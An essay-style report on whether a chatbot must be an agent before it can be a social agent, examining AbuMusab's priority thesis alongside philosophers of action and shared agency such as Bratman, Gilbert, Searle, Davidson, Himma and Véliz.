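# Must a chatbot be an agent before it can be a social agent?

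## The question and its terms

Social agency is the capacity to act in social life: to hold a conversation, make a promise, or work with someone on a shared task. Philosophers have discussed it in people, animals, and groups such as parliaments. Chatbots can now converse about almost anything using large language models, which are programs that learn to continue a text by training on huge amounts of writing. Some philosophers ask whether these chatbots are social agents too, and much of their disagreement depends on whether a chatbot is an agent of any kind. Syed AbuMusab (spelled Abumusab in his earlier work) holds in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents* that something must be an agent before it can be a social agent. Some critics reply that chatbots are not agents at all. Others reply that agency itself arises from social relations, so he has the order wrong.

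A user's message to a therapy chatbot illustrates the question. The user told it "I know you are not real", but still sent it pictures of a family outing to Disneyland, reported doing better and thanked it. Symons and Abumusab (2024) take the message from a 2020 work and say in *Social Agency for Artifacts* that this user seems to treat the chatbot as an agent worthy of respect, being polite to it and sharing family details with it.

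The user is plainly an agent in this exchange, having decided to write, chosen the pictures and given thanks. Whether the chatbot is one too depends on what kind of thing its reply was. If it acknowledged the pictures as a friend would, there was a second agent. If the message merely set off the reply, as a shout sets off an echo, the user was alone in the conversation. The user denied that anyone was there, but was polite as if someone were. Symons and Abumusab think such attitudes could not settle the matter, because a chatbot's status as an agent cannot depend on how people perceive it.

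### Agents, social agents and moral agents

An agent is something that acts, rather than merely behaving or being moved by outside forces. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a spot on a coral reef to anchor. A grain of sand in the same current might follow a similar path, but the explanation would be different, because only the larva uses its own resources and the information that reaches it to get something done.

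Philosophers have long disagreed about what acting requires. Some think every action must have beliefs and intentions behind it, some think it requires consciousness, and others require only a system that regulates its own interactions with its surroundings. Defining an agent as "something that acts" leaves this dispute open, so people can disagree about whether chatbots are agents while still meaning the same thing by "agent".

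A social agent is an agent that can perform social actions, such as conversing, promising or cooperating. A moral agent is an agent that others can properly hold morally responsible for what it does. Following the philosopher Timothy Nailer, AbuMusab takes each condition under which it is appropriate to hold someone responsible and restates it as an ability that a moral agent must have. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally. AbuMusab allows that plants and animals might be moral patients without being moral agents.

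An average adult is an agent, a social agent and a moral agent, so the three notions are easy to confuse. Dogs and infants help separate them, because they act, and act socially, but people do not normally hold them morally responsible for what they do. Abumusab (2023), in *Can Large Language Models as Chatbots be Social Agents?*, describes both as social entities whose social capacities fall short of an adult's. He treats agency and social agency as related, and each as a matter of degree.

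The verdicts are less certain for simpler agents. A bacterium counts as an agent on minimal accounts of agency, but it cannot converse, and AbuMusab denies that minimal agency is enough for the sociality he has in mind. He grants, however, that bacteria might be social agents in some minimal sense, since microbiologists speak of cooperation within a bacterial colony. A robot arm that builds car parts in a factory is a clearer example of an agent that is not a social agent, because it acts, on a minimal account, but takes no part in social life.

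That example persuades only those who already accept a minimal account of agency. A philosopher who ties action to intention will deny that the arm is an agent and will need another case of agency without sociality, perhaps an animal that lives alone. The dog and the infant are more widely accepted examples, because most people grant that both of them act, and almost nobody blames them as they would an adult.

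### The looser word in computer science

Computer scientists use "agent" far more freely. In a 2017 textbook that Symons and Abumusab quote, David Poole and Alan Mackworth define an agent as something that acts in an environment. Their examples include worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, companies and countries. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a stricter definition in their textbook, where a computer agent should work autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. Symons and Abumusab conclude that engineers apply the word to things ranging from something like a bacterium to the average human adult. They add that engineers have typically not considered the difference between acting and merely behaving.

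On the widest usage of "agent", the exchange with the therapy chatbot involved two agents. On that usage, there are also two agents whenever a householder turns up the heating, because the heating system counts as one.

"Agent" is now also a trade name. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing about Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, 2025) introduces chatbots as applications "also known as conversational agents, AI agents, voice assistants". Chai and Railton cite a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99 percent were exploring or developing AI agents. The figure describes product plans, so a philosopher could accept it and still deny that any machine acts.

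Chai and Railton prefer a profile to a definition. They list seven capacities, including representing the environment, having goals, planning, learning from results and working without outside control, and they allow each to come in degrees. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts itself when dust builds up has more, and Chai and Railton see little reason not to call it an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. Their approach is nearly as generous as the textbooks', but it does require people to say which capacities they have found in a machine before they call it an agent.

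### What "the chatbot" refers to

"Chatbot" needs as much care as "agent". AbuMusab's chapter uses "chatbots" and "LLMs" (large language models) interchangeably, as many people do in conversation, which makes it unclear which of several quite different things is meant.

The language model itself is a mathematical function. Its design and a very long list of numbers, called weights, determine how likely each possible next piece of a text is. A computer picks a piece, adds it to the text and runs the function again. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report three reasons that the philosopher David Chalmers gives for denying that the model is what people talk to. He argues that the model is an abstract object, which might never run on any machine, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves so differently in different settings that no coherent description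 of one individual fits it.

Strictly speaking, a chatbot is a product. A company takes one or more models and adds standing instructions, an interface and often some record of earlier conversations. Abumusab's 2023 abstract depends on this distinction between model and product, though the terms in his later chapter no longer mark it. He says there that language models used to write essays or advertisements are not social agents and possibly not agents at all, whereas chatbots are both. The same model can be used in an advertising tool and a companion chatbot, so if the companion is an agent and the tool is not, the agent cannot be the model.

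Not every chatbot contains a language model, either. Some customer-service bots only offer a menu in words, and AbuMusab excludes these from his claim, along with bots that follow if-then rules. The message about Disneyland was in print by 2020, so the program that received it may well have been one of these simpler bots.

The character is the person-like figure whom the user seems to meet. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) traces a chatbot's persona to a sequence of design choices: the training data, the later fine-tuning, the instructions placed before each conversation, the published statements of values that some developers write for their models, and decisions about what to display. A character can be separate from the person it resembles, as it was with CarynAI, one of the cases in Symons and Abumusab's paper. Caryn Marjorie, an influencer on Snapchat, sold conversation with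 a "virtual girlfriend" in her own likeness at a dollar a minute, and had about 1,000 clients by May 2023. Developers had trained the bot on her video and audio recordings, and she took no part in the conversations herself.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a character is anything at all. Jonathan Birch calls the continuing presence of a companion an illusion, because one step of a conversation might run in a data centre in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, with only the written record to connect them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, approaches talk with chatbots through make-believe. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply to Birch that the character is located in the conversation, where user and model each try to predict the other, so the number of machines involved does not matter.

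Keeling and Street compare a conversation with a chatbot with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which two people play a queen and a bard. The two players account for everything the queen and the bard do, so explaining the game doesn't require four minds. Keeling and Street doubt that a chatbot's character can be reduced in a similar way, and argue that the best way to predict the conversation is to attribute beliefs and desires to the character. On one theory of mind, that is enough for the character to have them. They don't argue for this theory, and they claim only that their view is plausible, so a reader who rejects the theory has no reason yet to count the character as a second party.

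Other candidates lie between the model and the character. Beckmann and Butlin make a case for the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on a single conversation, whichever machines it uses, though they also take seriously two views on which personas help determine what counts as the individual. Chalmers prefers the whole thread of a conversation, because a product may switch models partway through. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the interlocutor as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it is an agent in the full sense. He came to the problem partly through correspondence, and Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him on the hundreds of e-mails he has received from people after extended exchanges with a language model.

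A tool-using system, finally, puts a model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a purchase. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model continues for as many steps as the task takes. Chai and Railton contrast this with early versions of ChatGPT, which only reacted to prompts. If a user asks for a cinema ticket, a tool-using system might look up what is showing, check the reviews, consider what the user has liked before and buy the ticket, all without further instruction. Claude Code, which writes and runs software, is one of their current examples.

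Suppose someone sent the Disneyland pictures to a companion product today. The model's weights would not change. The company might have the pictures on its servers. The character would sound delighted. If the product had tools, it might also put a note in the user's calendar for the next family trip. The answer to "Did the chatbot do anything?" could be different for the model, the company, the character and the product with tools, and people who argue about chatbots in general often have different ones of these in mind.

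### The priority thesis

AbuMusab writes that "agency is necessary for social and moral agency, but it is not sufficient". He repeats the claim at the end of the chapter, saying that a system "must first be an agent" and must then have at least one social property of the right kind. In this report, the "priority thesis" is the claim that a system must be an individual agent before it can be a social agent. The thesis allows for agents that are not social agents, and the factory arm is meant as an example. If the thesis is true, showing that a chatbot is a social agent also shows that it is an agent.

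"First" also has a second meaning in AbuMusab's text, which concerns the order of inquiry. In a footnote he says that talk of social or moral agency "stands on shaky grounds" until someone has established agency for AI systems. This advice does not follow from the condition alone. A biologist can accept that every mammal is an animal without first proving that each new mammal is an animal.

The thesis also requires the same entity to have both agency and sociability. Finding agency in the loop that buys the cinema ticket and sociability in the character that chats about the film would not be enough.

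The place of moral agency is less settled. The chapter makes agency a condition for both social agency and moral agency but states no link between those two. The joint paper, in a passage on the philosopher Anna Strasser, says that an AI system must be a social agent to be a moral agent. On that account, agency is required for social agency, which is in turn required for moral agency.

The debate in this form is recent. Abumusab begins his abstract, published on 10 May 2023 for a conference on computer ethics in Chicago, with a lecture that Chalmers gave in New York in October 2022. An audience member asked whether people could form relationships with language models, and most of the room gasped and laughed. In response, Abumusab defends chatbots first as agents and then as social agents, and his abstract is the first to state that order. His argument for agency is brief. If bacteria are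 agents, he writes, "then certainly a chatbot is". He also credits chatbots with intentions and goals.

He and John Symons, his colleague at the University of Kansas, had by then submitted their joint paper, which the journal *Digital Society* published in 2024. In it they argue more carefully for the first step, that chatbots are agents, and they do so without relying on intentions. They test chatbots against conditions for minimal agency that other philosophers had drawn up with simple organisms in mind. In the chapter, he cites that paper, assumes that chatbots are agents, and argues from their capacity to converse that they are social agents too. His fullest defence of the first step is therefore in the joint paper, but there he and Symons find the agency of chatbots "at the social or conversational level", which makes it harder to say that they established agency before they turned to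 anything social.

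## The argument that agency must come first

People who say that agency comes before social agency may mean any of four things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

### Four meanings of "before"

According to the priority thesis, agency is a necessary condition for social agency. Similarly, everyone who sings in a duet is a singer, though many singers only sing alone.

"Before" can also refer to an order of explanation. On this reading, we understand social agency by starting from what an individual can do alone and adding to it, as one might explain a duet by describing what each singer does and how each adjusts to the other. A necessary condition does not guarantee that such an explanation exists. Every bishop in chess is a piece, and most pieces are not bishops, yet nobody explains a bishop by taking a plain piece and adding something, because every piece is already a bishop,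 a rook or some other kind. Nor does such an explanation guarantee a necessary condition, because it might cover only some cases. A music teacher who explains how two soloists can put together a duet has not shown that every duet comes about in that way.

An order of development is an order in time. A baby might reach for a rattle some months before it can play peekaboo, and so act alone before it acts with anyone. But an earlier stage need not be a condition of a later one. Many babies crawl before they walk, and some walk without ever having crawled. A condition also need not come earlier than what depends on it. A kitten must be an animal to be a mammal, but it becomes both at the same moment. The order of explanation doesn't determine the order in time either. We explain a triangle by its three sides, yet the triangle is complete at the same moment as its third side.

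An order of inquiry is advice about which question to answer first. A museum trying to find out whether Vermeer painted a picture might start by dating the canvas, since a canvas woven in 1900 would rule him out. The necessary condition gives some support to similar advice about chatbots. If they are not agents, they are not social agents, and nobody needs to study their conversations to find out. But the same condition also allows the opposite order. If the museum found a letter in which Vermeer described painting the picture, it could conclude that the canvas was old enough without testing it. Which question should come first depends on the available evidence. The museum might also date the canvas first only because the laboratory is free, so an order of inquiry doesn't imply any of the other three claims.

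### Where AbuMusab's statements fall

AbuMusab commits himself most clearly to the claim that agency is necessary for social agency. When he states this claim, he adds that being a social agent "is sufficient for agency", which is logically equivalent. Good evidence of social agency would then settle both questions at once, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to settle agency first.

When AbuMusab writes that a system "must first be an agent," he is describing a specification. "First" and "second" number its requirements, and an engineer could meet both at once. He borrows from Raymond Turner, who writes on the philosophy of computing, the idea that scientists change a theory that does not fit a phenomenon, whereas engineers change an artifact that does not fit its specification. AbuMusab wants his account both to explain existing chatbots and to specify for engineers what a future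 social agent would need.

Abumusab explicitly puts agency first in his footnote about "shaky grounds" and in the 2023 abstract. In the abstract he also makes the milder claim that considering chatbots as agents makes it easier to think of them as social agents. That may well be true of his readers, but a step can make a conclusion easier to accept without being necessary for it. His procedure has a precedent in the work of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who, according to Symons and Abumusab, set out in 2004 to establish moral agency for AI systems by first showing that the systems were agents.

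AbuMusab's only claim about development is that agency, social agency and moral agency probably all emerged gradually. He uses it to argue against philosophers who require a full set of human mental states, and he does not say which of the three came first.

The order of explanation is harder to find in his work. He thinks a social agent needs a social property that enables it to perform social actions. Google's search engine has the social property of being popular, but popularity does not enable anything to perform such actions. This suggests that a social agent is an agent that also has the right social ability. But he does not offer a theory, and he doubts that anyone could give necessary and sufficient conditions for sociality.

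### The argument from action

AbuMusab does not defend the necessary condition step by step, but his remarks about social actions supply the materials for an argument:

1. A social agent can perform social actions.
2. Social actions are actions.
3. Only agents can perform actions.
4. So every social agent is an agent.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first of them simply spells out what "social agent" means, and AbuMusab's chosen social action is conversation.

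Premise 2 seems safe if "social" works like "fast", since fast cars are cars. But toy cars are not real cars, and a critic who thinks that chatbots only pretend to promise could say that their "social actions" are not real actions either.

One of AbuMusab's own examples raises a problem here. In a footnote, he considers a teddy bear that says "hi" when a child squeezes its paw. He denies that the bear is a social agent, because it cannot carry a conversation beyond the greeting. Yet he also describes saying "hi" as the only social action the bear can perform. If it is a social action, then by premises 2 and 3 the bear is an agent, which few people will want to accept. He could reply that the greeting is a sound with a social effect and not really an action. He would then need a reason to treat a chatbot's replies differently, presumably that a chatbot fits its replies to what the user writes.

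Premise 3 is true by definition if an agent is something that acts, but "act" may change its meaning between premises 1 and 3. Symons and Abumusab insist that an action is more than a reflex or a link in a causal chain. Yet they explain chatbots' social actions as interventions in friendships, commerce, sexual relationships and political life. A flood can change all of these in a town without acting. If "social action" means only having effects on social life, premise 3 gives us no reason to think that whatever has those effects is an agent. Symons and Abumusab also argue that chatbots regulate their own replies, and the argument from action needs separate support for that claim.

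### A truth about words

If "act" keeps one meaning throughout, the argument is hard to resist, but perhaps only because of how people have defined the terms. If we define a social agent as a kind of agent, then every social agent is an agent by definition. That leaves open whether something could take part in social life without being an agent.

A baby asleep at its own naming ceremony does nothing, but it has the central part and the ceremony could not go ahead without it. The baby is an agent at other times, so the example shows only that having a part in a social event is different from acting in it. With some software, we cannot assume that the participant is ever an agent. Symons and Abumusab describe Duet, an assistant that Google was then about to add to its video-meeting service. It could attend a meeting in a user's place, deliver the user's main points and take notes. They ask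 whether colleagues would put up with talking to a proxy, and what would happen if everyone sent one.

If Duet is a tool, the absent employee takes part in the meeting through it, much as a voter takes part in an election by post. If Duet is an agent, the meeting has an extra participant. But colleagues might also have to respond to points that the employee never thought of and that the software did not, in any full sense, make. Something would then have a part in the meeting without any social agent performing that part. The priority thesis allows for this because it is only about social agents.

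The claim that a social agent must be an agent is true by definition, but it is still useful because it rules out saying that chatbots are social agents but not agents, which might otherwise seem an appealing compromise. People who deny that chatbots are agents therefore need another way to describe what happens when somebody chats with one.

People who accept the argument can still disagree about chatbots, because they can start from different claims. A critic might start from the claim that chatbots are not agents, infer that they cannot perform social actions, and conclude that nobody has ever really had a conversation with one. Symons and Abumusab start from the claim that people do converse with chatbots. A conversation has distinguishable interlocutors, they say, so there is a case for counting the chatbot as one of them. They call the critic's denial "question-begging".

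The charge of begging the question is fair only against a critic who gives no independent reason for denying that chatbots are agents. A philosopher who has argued that action requires intentions, and that chatbots have none, has given such a reason. Symons and Abumusab appeal to common sense for their own starting point, that "a conversation of some sort" often takes place between people and chatbots. But elsewhere in the same paper they argue that common sense is too coarse and too easily misled to judge which machines are agents. It may be more reliable about conversations, but if only agents can converse, anyone who mistakes a chatbot for an agent is also wrong to think it can hold a conversation.

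### Social agency as a kind of agency

Someone could accept that every social agent is an agent but object that we don't need to show that a chatbot is an agent first. A child can see that an apple is red without first establishing that it has a colour, and no extra ingredient turns colour in general into red. If social agency is a kind of agency as red is a kind of colour, then showing that a chatbot is a social agent also shows that it is an agent.

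Symons and Abumusab's own view invites this objection, though they do not raise it. They distinguish kinds of agency by the domain in which a system acts. They classify chatbots as agents "in the social domain" and write that a system that acts in an agent-like way in social settings might have no agency elsewhere. By contrast, they credit a Tesla on autopilot with a good deal of agency in space and time but little or no social agency. The car cannot readily adapt to local customs. When an ambulance has to get through a narrow street, for example, pedestrians in Lisbon might expect a car to come right up to the pavement or even onto it, while the same move might alarm people in San Francisco. If the chatbot is the Tesla's opposite, with agency only in the social domain, it has no non-social agency that could come first.

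Symons and Abumusab quote Philip Brey's remark that moral agency "is a special kind of agency", which would support the same reasoning about moral agents. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, treats the individual and the collective as two modes of agency, and also distinguishes moral from legal agency. Such a classification doesn't require an entity to have the individual mode before the collective one. However, Fourie's collective agents are groups such as corporations, so we can't infer from his typology how a single chatbot's social agency is related to its agency in general.

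AbuMusab's statements mostly suggest a different view. In the abstract he calls social agency "a related but separate scale", and in the chapter he lists being an agent and having a social property as two requirements. On this view, a social agent is more like a square than like a red thing. A square is a rectangle with equal sides, so one can test separately whether a shape has right angles and whether its sides are equal.

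The two-step picture seems to fit some social actions better than others. AbuMusab cites work by the psychologist Crystal Silver and colleagues, who count doing a crossword while someone looks over your shoulder as a case of social agency. The solver would be doing much the same thing alone. A promise is harder to separate from its audience, because without someone to receive it, the speaker is only saying some words. A defender of the two-step picture will answer that saying the words is the individual action and that the listener turns it into a promise. This answer works for people, who can say things to themselves. It is less clear what a chatbot would be doing alone, since it normally produces its words as a reply to someone.

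Even if every social agent is an agent, as every square is a rectangle, inquiry need not begin with agency. Someone with only a tape measure can prove that a figure is a square by measuring four equal sides and two equal diagonals, and it follows that the figure is a rectangle. Likewise, direct evidence that a chatbot is a social agent, if there is any, would also show that it is an agent.

The best defence of AbuMusab's advice is that such evidence may not be available for chatbots. If you phoned a friend and heard "Hello?", a pause, "How are you?" and another pause, you might answer several times before you realised that you were talking to a recording. The exchange would have sounded the same if your friend had picked up. When something that does not act could produce the same evidence of a social action, it makes sense to look for some further sign that anything is acting. One odd question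 would be enough to expose the recording, because the next line would come out unchanged. But that question only rules out one particular imitation, which is a much smaller task than settling what agency is and whether chatbots have it. AbuMusab's advice is sound when limited to checks of this kind, and the necessary condition does not require settling those larger questions.

### Searle and Bratman on acting together

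The case for explaining agency before social agency draws on an older debate about what it is for people to do something together. John Searle imagined people scattered around a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. He then imagined them making the same movements as part of a dance performed in the park. Only the dancers are acting together, although an onlooker might see no difference.

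The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that Searle attributed the difference to intention. Everyone in both scenes has an intention like "I am running to the shelter", but the dancers' intention derives from another, which each would express as "We are running to the shelter". Searle called this a we-intention. It belongs to an individual mind and does not require other people. A man might think he is helping a driver push a stalled car when the driver is only stretching before a run, or when he has hallucinated the driver. He would still have a we-intention.

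So Searle did not need to posit group minds, but he also denied that we-intentions are ordinary intentions with some beliefs added. He imagined a graduating class of business students who have all read Adam Smith on the invisible hand. Each intends to play his part in helping humanity by pursuing his own interests. Even if each believes that the others are doing the same, they are not acting together, because they are not cooperating. Searle concluded that the cooperative intention is basic. His view therefore supports only half of the argument that agency must come first. Social intentions exist in individuals, but intentions about solitary action do not explain them.

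Michael Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) begins with the planning that people do on their own. His example is his plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan is partial, because he can decide later how to travel from the airport. It also puts him under rational pressure to find some means of getting to Boston, to avoid conflicting plans, such as a trip to Paris, and not to keep reconsidering without new information.

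Bratman then gives five conditions that two such planners must meet to share an intention to travel to Boston together. Each intends that the two of them make the trip. Each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car. Each intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that they will respond to one another along the way. Other things being equal, each will keep the intention only as long as the other does. Finally, all of this is largely out in the open between them.

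These conditions are supposed to produce cooperation without any new kind of intention. Suppose that one traveller needs help with the luggage. The other intends that they both get to Boston, and anyone who intends an end is under pressure to take the necessary means, so the other traveller has a reason to help. Each traveller also has a reason not to get in the other's way, because doing so would be inconsistent with their own plans. Bratman does not need a separate rule of teamwork, because the rules of individual planning are enough once the intentions are about what both people will do.

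J. David Velleman raised a difficulty for the first of these conditions. Intending something seems to mean settling that it will happen, and I can't settle what we do if part of the decision is yours. Bratman replies that when our intentions depend on one another, I can be fairly confident that you will keep intending the trip if I do. I can then intend our trip without taking the decision away from you. Philosophers still disagree about whether I can predict your intention in this way and also treat you as a partner.

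This is the most developed case for explaining social agency by individual agency, but Bratman makes limited claims for it. He offers sufficient conditions for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary, allowing that different psychological mechanisms might play the same role in other cases. He also thinks there may well be creatures that plan individually but cannot share intentions, which fits the claim that not every agent is a social agent. Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, says Bratman's 2014 book aims to establish continuity between small-scale social life and individual planning. Such continuity shows that social agency can come from individual agency, but not that it has no other source.

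Asarnow argues in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* that small children and some animals are capable of sophisticated social interaction even though they lack the plan-like intentions Bratman relies on. This counts against making planning the starting point for all social agency. But Asarnow still explains the children's and animals' social abilities reductively, so a simpler form of individual agency could be the starting point instead.

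Conversation is one of Bratman's standard examples of acting together, so his theory is relevant to AbuMusab's claim about chatbots. But Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, leaves out exchanges in which a language teacher guides a novice, because he is concerned with cases where neither party has authority over the other. Many people use chatbots as assistants that carry out instructions, and those exchanges may fall outside his theory for the same reason, whether or not chatbots are agents.

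### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert denies that shared intentions can be built out of personal ones. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue cannot keep up. Sue has the right to rebuke him, and Gilbert thinks this right is part of what walking together is. If Jack merely planned to walk near Sue, she might be disappointed in him, but he would owe her nothing. Gilbert concludes in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that people share an intention if and only if they have a joint commitment to intend something "as a body". On her view, they create this commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, and none of them can cancel it alone.

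Her disagreement with Bratman is clearest when people make a joint commitment that they don't personally intend to keep. Suppose Marta and José insincerely agree to walk to the bank together, each privately intending to stop. On Gilbert's account, they still have a collective goal because they agreed. Bratman replies in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* that such a goal could not explain how people coordinate. If anything, Marta and José's actual intentions would explain why the walk breaks down. He thinks Gilbert treats what people normally owe each other when they act together as part of acting together itself.

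Bratman also doubts that the obligations are always there. He points to people who join in because of coercion or deception, and to a string quartet of Ayn Rand enthusiasts who announce that they have no obligations to each other and then play beautifully. Gilbert answers that the obligations she has in mind are not moral ones, so they can survive even coercion. This protects her account from the examples, but she must still say what sort of obligation remains, and critics complain that "joint commitment" only renames it.

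If Gilbert is right, Bratman's order of explanation fails, because acting together involves something that no collection of personal plans can supply. Her view is much less of a threat to the claim that a social agent must first be an agent. Jack and Sue become jointly committed by expressing their readiness, which seems to be something each of them does. Critics call this account circular because, they argue, expressing readiness to one another is already a shared activity and so presupposes a joint commitment. She can avoid the circle by treating each expression as an individual act, but then individual agents must exist before any joint commitment does. If she treats the expressions as joint from the start, individual agency no longer has to come first in the explanation, but the circle returns.

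Groups come closer to a real exception. Philip Pettit discusses groups whose decisions differ from those of their members. Suppose three colleagues will take the train from the airport only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails on only one count, and each picks a different one, so all three are personally against the train. If they vote on each count separately, the train passes each by two votes to one, and the group decides to take it. Pettit argues that a group which regularly reasons this way can have a mind of its own. If so, social relations among the members come first in explaining the group's agency, though the members were already agents before they voted on anything.

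Searle and Bratman describe participants who have intentions, so a chatbot without intentions could not act together with anyone in the ways they describe. But Bratman allows for other ways of acting together. A critic who wants to exclude chatbots from conversation altogether therefore has to show that nothing can act without intentions.

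## Accounts that require beliefs, intentions or consciousness

Anyone who accepts the priority thesis has to set the standard for agency carefully, because anything that fails it also fails to be a social agent. If acting requires intentions, a chatbot that has none is not a social agent, however well it converses, and neither is a six-month-old baby that has none, even while it laughs at peekaboo.

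Symons and Abumusab call a view a "threshold account" if it draws one sharp line between agents and everything else, usually at intentions, beliefs or consciousness. They reject all such accounts, but they group together views that differ a good deal, and some of the philosophers they criticise were writing mainly about moral agency.

### Anscombe and Davidson on intentional action

Much of the later philosophy of action starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's article *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). According to New World Encyclopedia's *Action (philosophy)*, Anscombe's test for whether an action is intentional is whether the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which the answer gives the person's reason. If you ask a woman why she is standing at the stove, she may say that she wants soup, but if you ask why her eyelid is twitching, she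 can only give a cause, such as tiredness.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Anscombe and Davidson both explained action through intentional action. On this view, something done by accident can still be an action. Suppose you turn on the light and alert a burglar you didn't know was there. Alerting the burglar is something you did, because the same event was also your turning on the light, which you did on purpose. A chatbot without intentions could not do anything by accident in this sense. If its reply offended a user, offending them would not count as something the chatbot did, because it had not written the reply on purpose.

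Davidson added that beliefs and desires cause an intentional action and also make it reasonable from the agent's point of view. The woman goes to the stove because she wants soup and believes there is some in the pot. Many of Davidson's successors add intentions as separate states, since people can want to do things they never plan to do. Anscombe did not hold the causal theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among the critics who think that attempts to build action out of simpler parts must fail.

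The right mental states also have to cause the behaviour in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He forms the intention to loosen his grip, and this unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His intention caused him to let go, but he did not perform an action. Philosophers still argue about how to exclude such cases. Similarly, finding a belief-like state in a chatbot's language model and showing that it affected a reply would not be enough to show that the reply was an action.

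This theory has trouble explaining conversation even when both speakers are human, because people seldom plan their sentences. Some philosophers cite conversation and jazz improvisation as skilled actions that we can explain without any inner representation of a goal. Defenders of the standard theory answer that such skills usually serve longer-term intentions. Two friends may chat about their holiday without planning their remarks, but both intend to decide where to go. If the defenders are right, a chatbot's fluency matters less than whether it has any purpose in the conversation as a whole.

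### Himma, Brey and Véliz

*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (Himma, 2009) defines an agent as something that can have intentional mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, that directly cause what it does. Himma counts people and dogs as agents but not trees, because growing leaves is not an act. He does not require rational thought for agency, since he thinks dogs cannot deliberate about reasons. But he also makes the stronger claim, quoted by Symons and Abumusab, that consciousness "seems to be presupposed by the simpler notions of agency itself".

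That definition does not mention consciousness. To conclude that agents must be conscious, Himma needs the further premise that only conscious beings can have beliefs or intentions, which is disputed. His clearest argument for requiring consciousness is that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame. This is a reason to think that moral agents must be conscious, but Himma distinguishes moral agency from agency, and the argument doesn't show that a dog needs consciousness to chase a squirrel.

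The philosopher Jen Semler disputes even Himma's claim that moral agents must be conscious. According to the research group MINT Lab's summary of her article, *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, she argues that something without consciousness could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. If she is right that it could act, Himma's claim that agency requires consciousness also fails.

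In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) replies to philosophers who had extended moral agency to simple objects. Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson, for instance, counted a speed bump as a moral agent; unlike a pothole, it is designed to slow cars down. Brey objects that such artifacts cannot deliberate about right and wrong, and that nobody expects them to behave morally or holds them responsible. He prefers to call them "moral factors", a term for anything that makes a moral difference within some arrangement of people and things.

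Brey, referring to Davidson, says that actions depend on rational thought and intentional states, and then moves on to moral agents. In his example, John acts when he drinks milk because he fears that he is dehydrated and believes the milk will help, but merely behaves when he blinks because sand has got into his eye. Brey's objections to the speed bump leave open whether a simpler kind of agency could exist without rational thought.

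Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that do everything morally responsible people do but feel nothing. She argues that they could not be moral agents, because nobody who has never felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it, and that algorithms are not moral agents for the same reason. She gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. In her view, the robot is only following an instruction, and the person's struggle is not a reason for it to help, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like.

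Véliz adds that you can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. This contrast is less clear now that a chatbot can change its answer when a user argues against it. She could reply that the argument still doesn't matter to the chatbot, and she holds that a moral agent's reasons must matter to it.

Symons and Abumusab object that Véliz shifts between agency and moral agency. But she defines an agent loosely, as "roughly, an entity that can be the source of action", without mentioning sentience. When she remarks that tornadoes also operate without human help, she denies only that such independence is enough to show that something is an agent. A chatbot might therefore be an agent on her definition without being a moral agent. If robots have no desires, as Véliz says, Davidson's theory would exclude them from agency too, but she uses the claim to show that they cannot act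 for moral reasons.

### Infants, animals and people with disabilities

Symons and Abumusab object that threshold accounts exclude beings we already recognise as agents. They ask whether dolphins, bonobos and human infants meet the standard, and whether even typical adults always do. A young child or a chimpanzee may grab a toy from someone else to play with it, without understanding the consequences. People with some cognitive disabilities form intentions and act on them even if they cannot fully grasp what those intentions rationally commit them to. A definition that required a certain level of rationality would wrongly classify them as not acting.

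This is a good objection to any account that requires rational thought, including Brey's if he means it to cover every agent. It also counts against Davidson's later view that only human beings have the relevant beliefs and desires, which he based on the idea that having them requires language. His reason for excluding dogs favours chatbots, since they can produce language. But Davidson treated language as a necessary condition for belief, so producing it would not prove that a chatbot believed anything.

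The toy example is a much weaker objection to the basic idea that action requires intentions. Symons and Abumusab describe the child as wanting to play with the toy and as taking it intentionally. This description fits Davidson's theory, on which the child grabs the toy because she wants it and believes that grabbing will get it. Himma, who ties agency to such states, can count the child as an agent as easily as he counts the dog. A chatbot won't automatically meet a standard low enough for the child, because it may not want anything.

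To refute the requirement itself, Symons and Abumusab need a case of agency without beliefs, desires or intentions. Their candidates are very simple organisms that regulate their own interactions with their environment. Defenders of the standard theory can accept these cases too, by saying that the theory describes only intentional agency and that there are more basic kinds.

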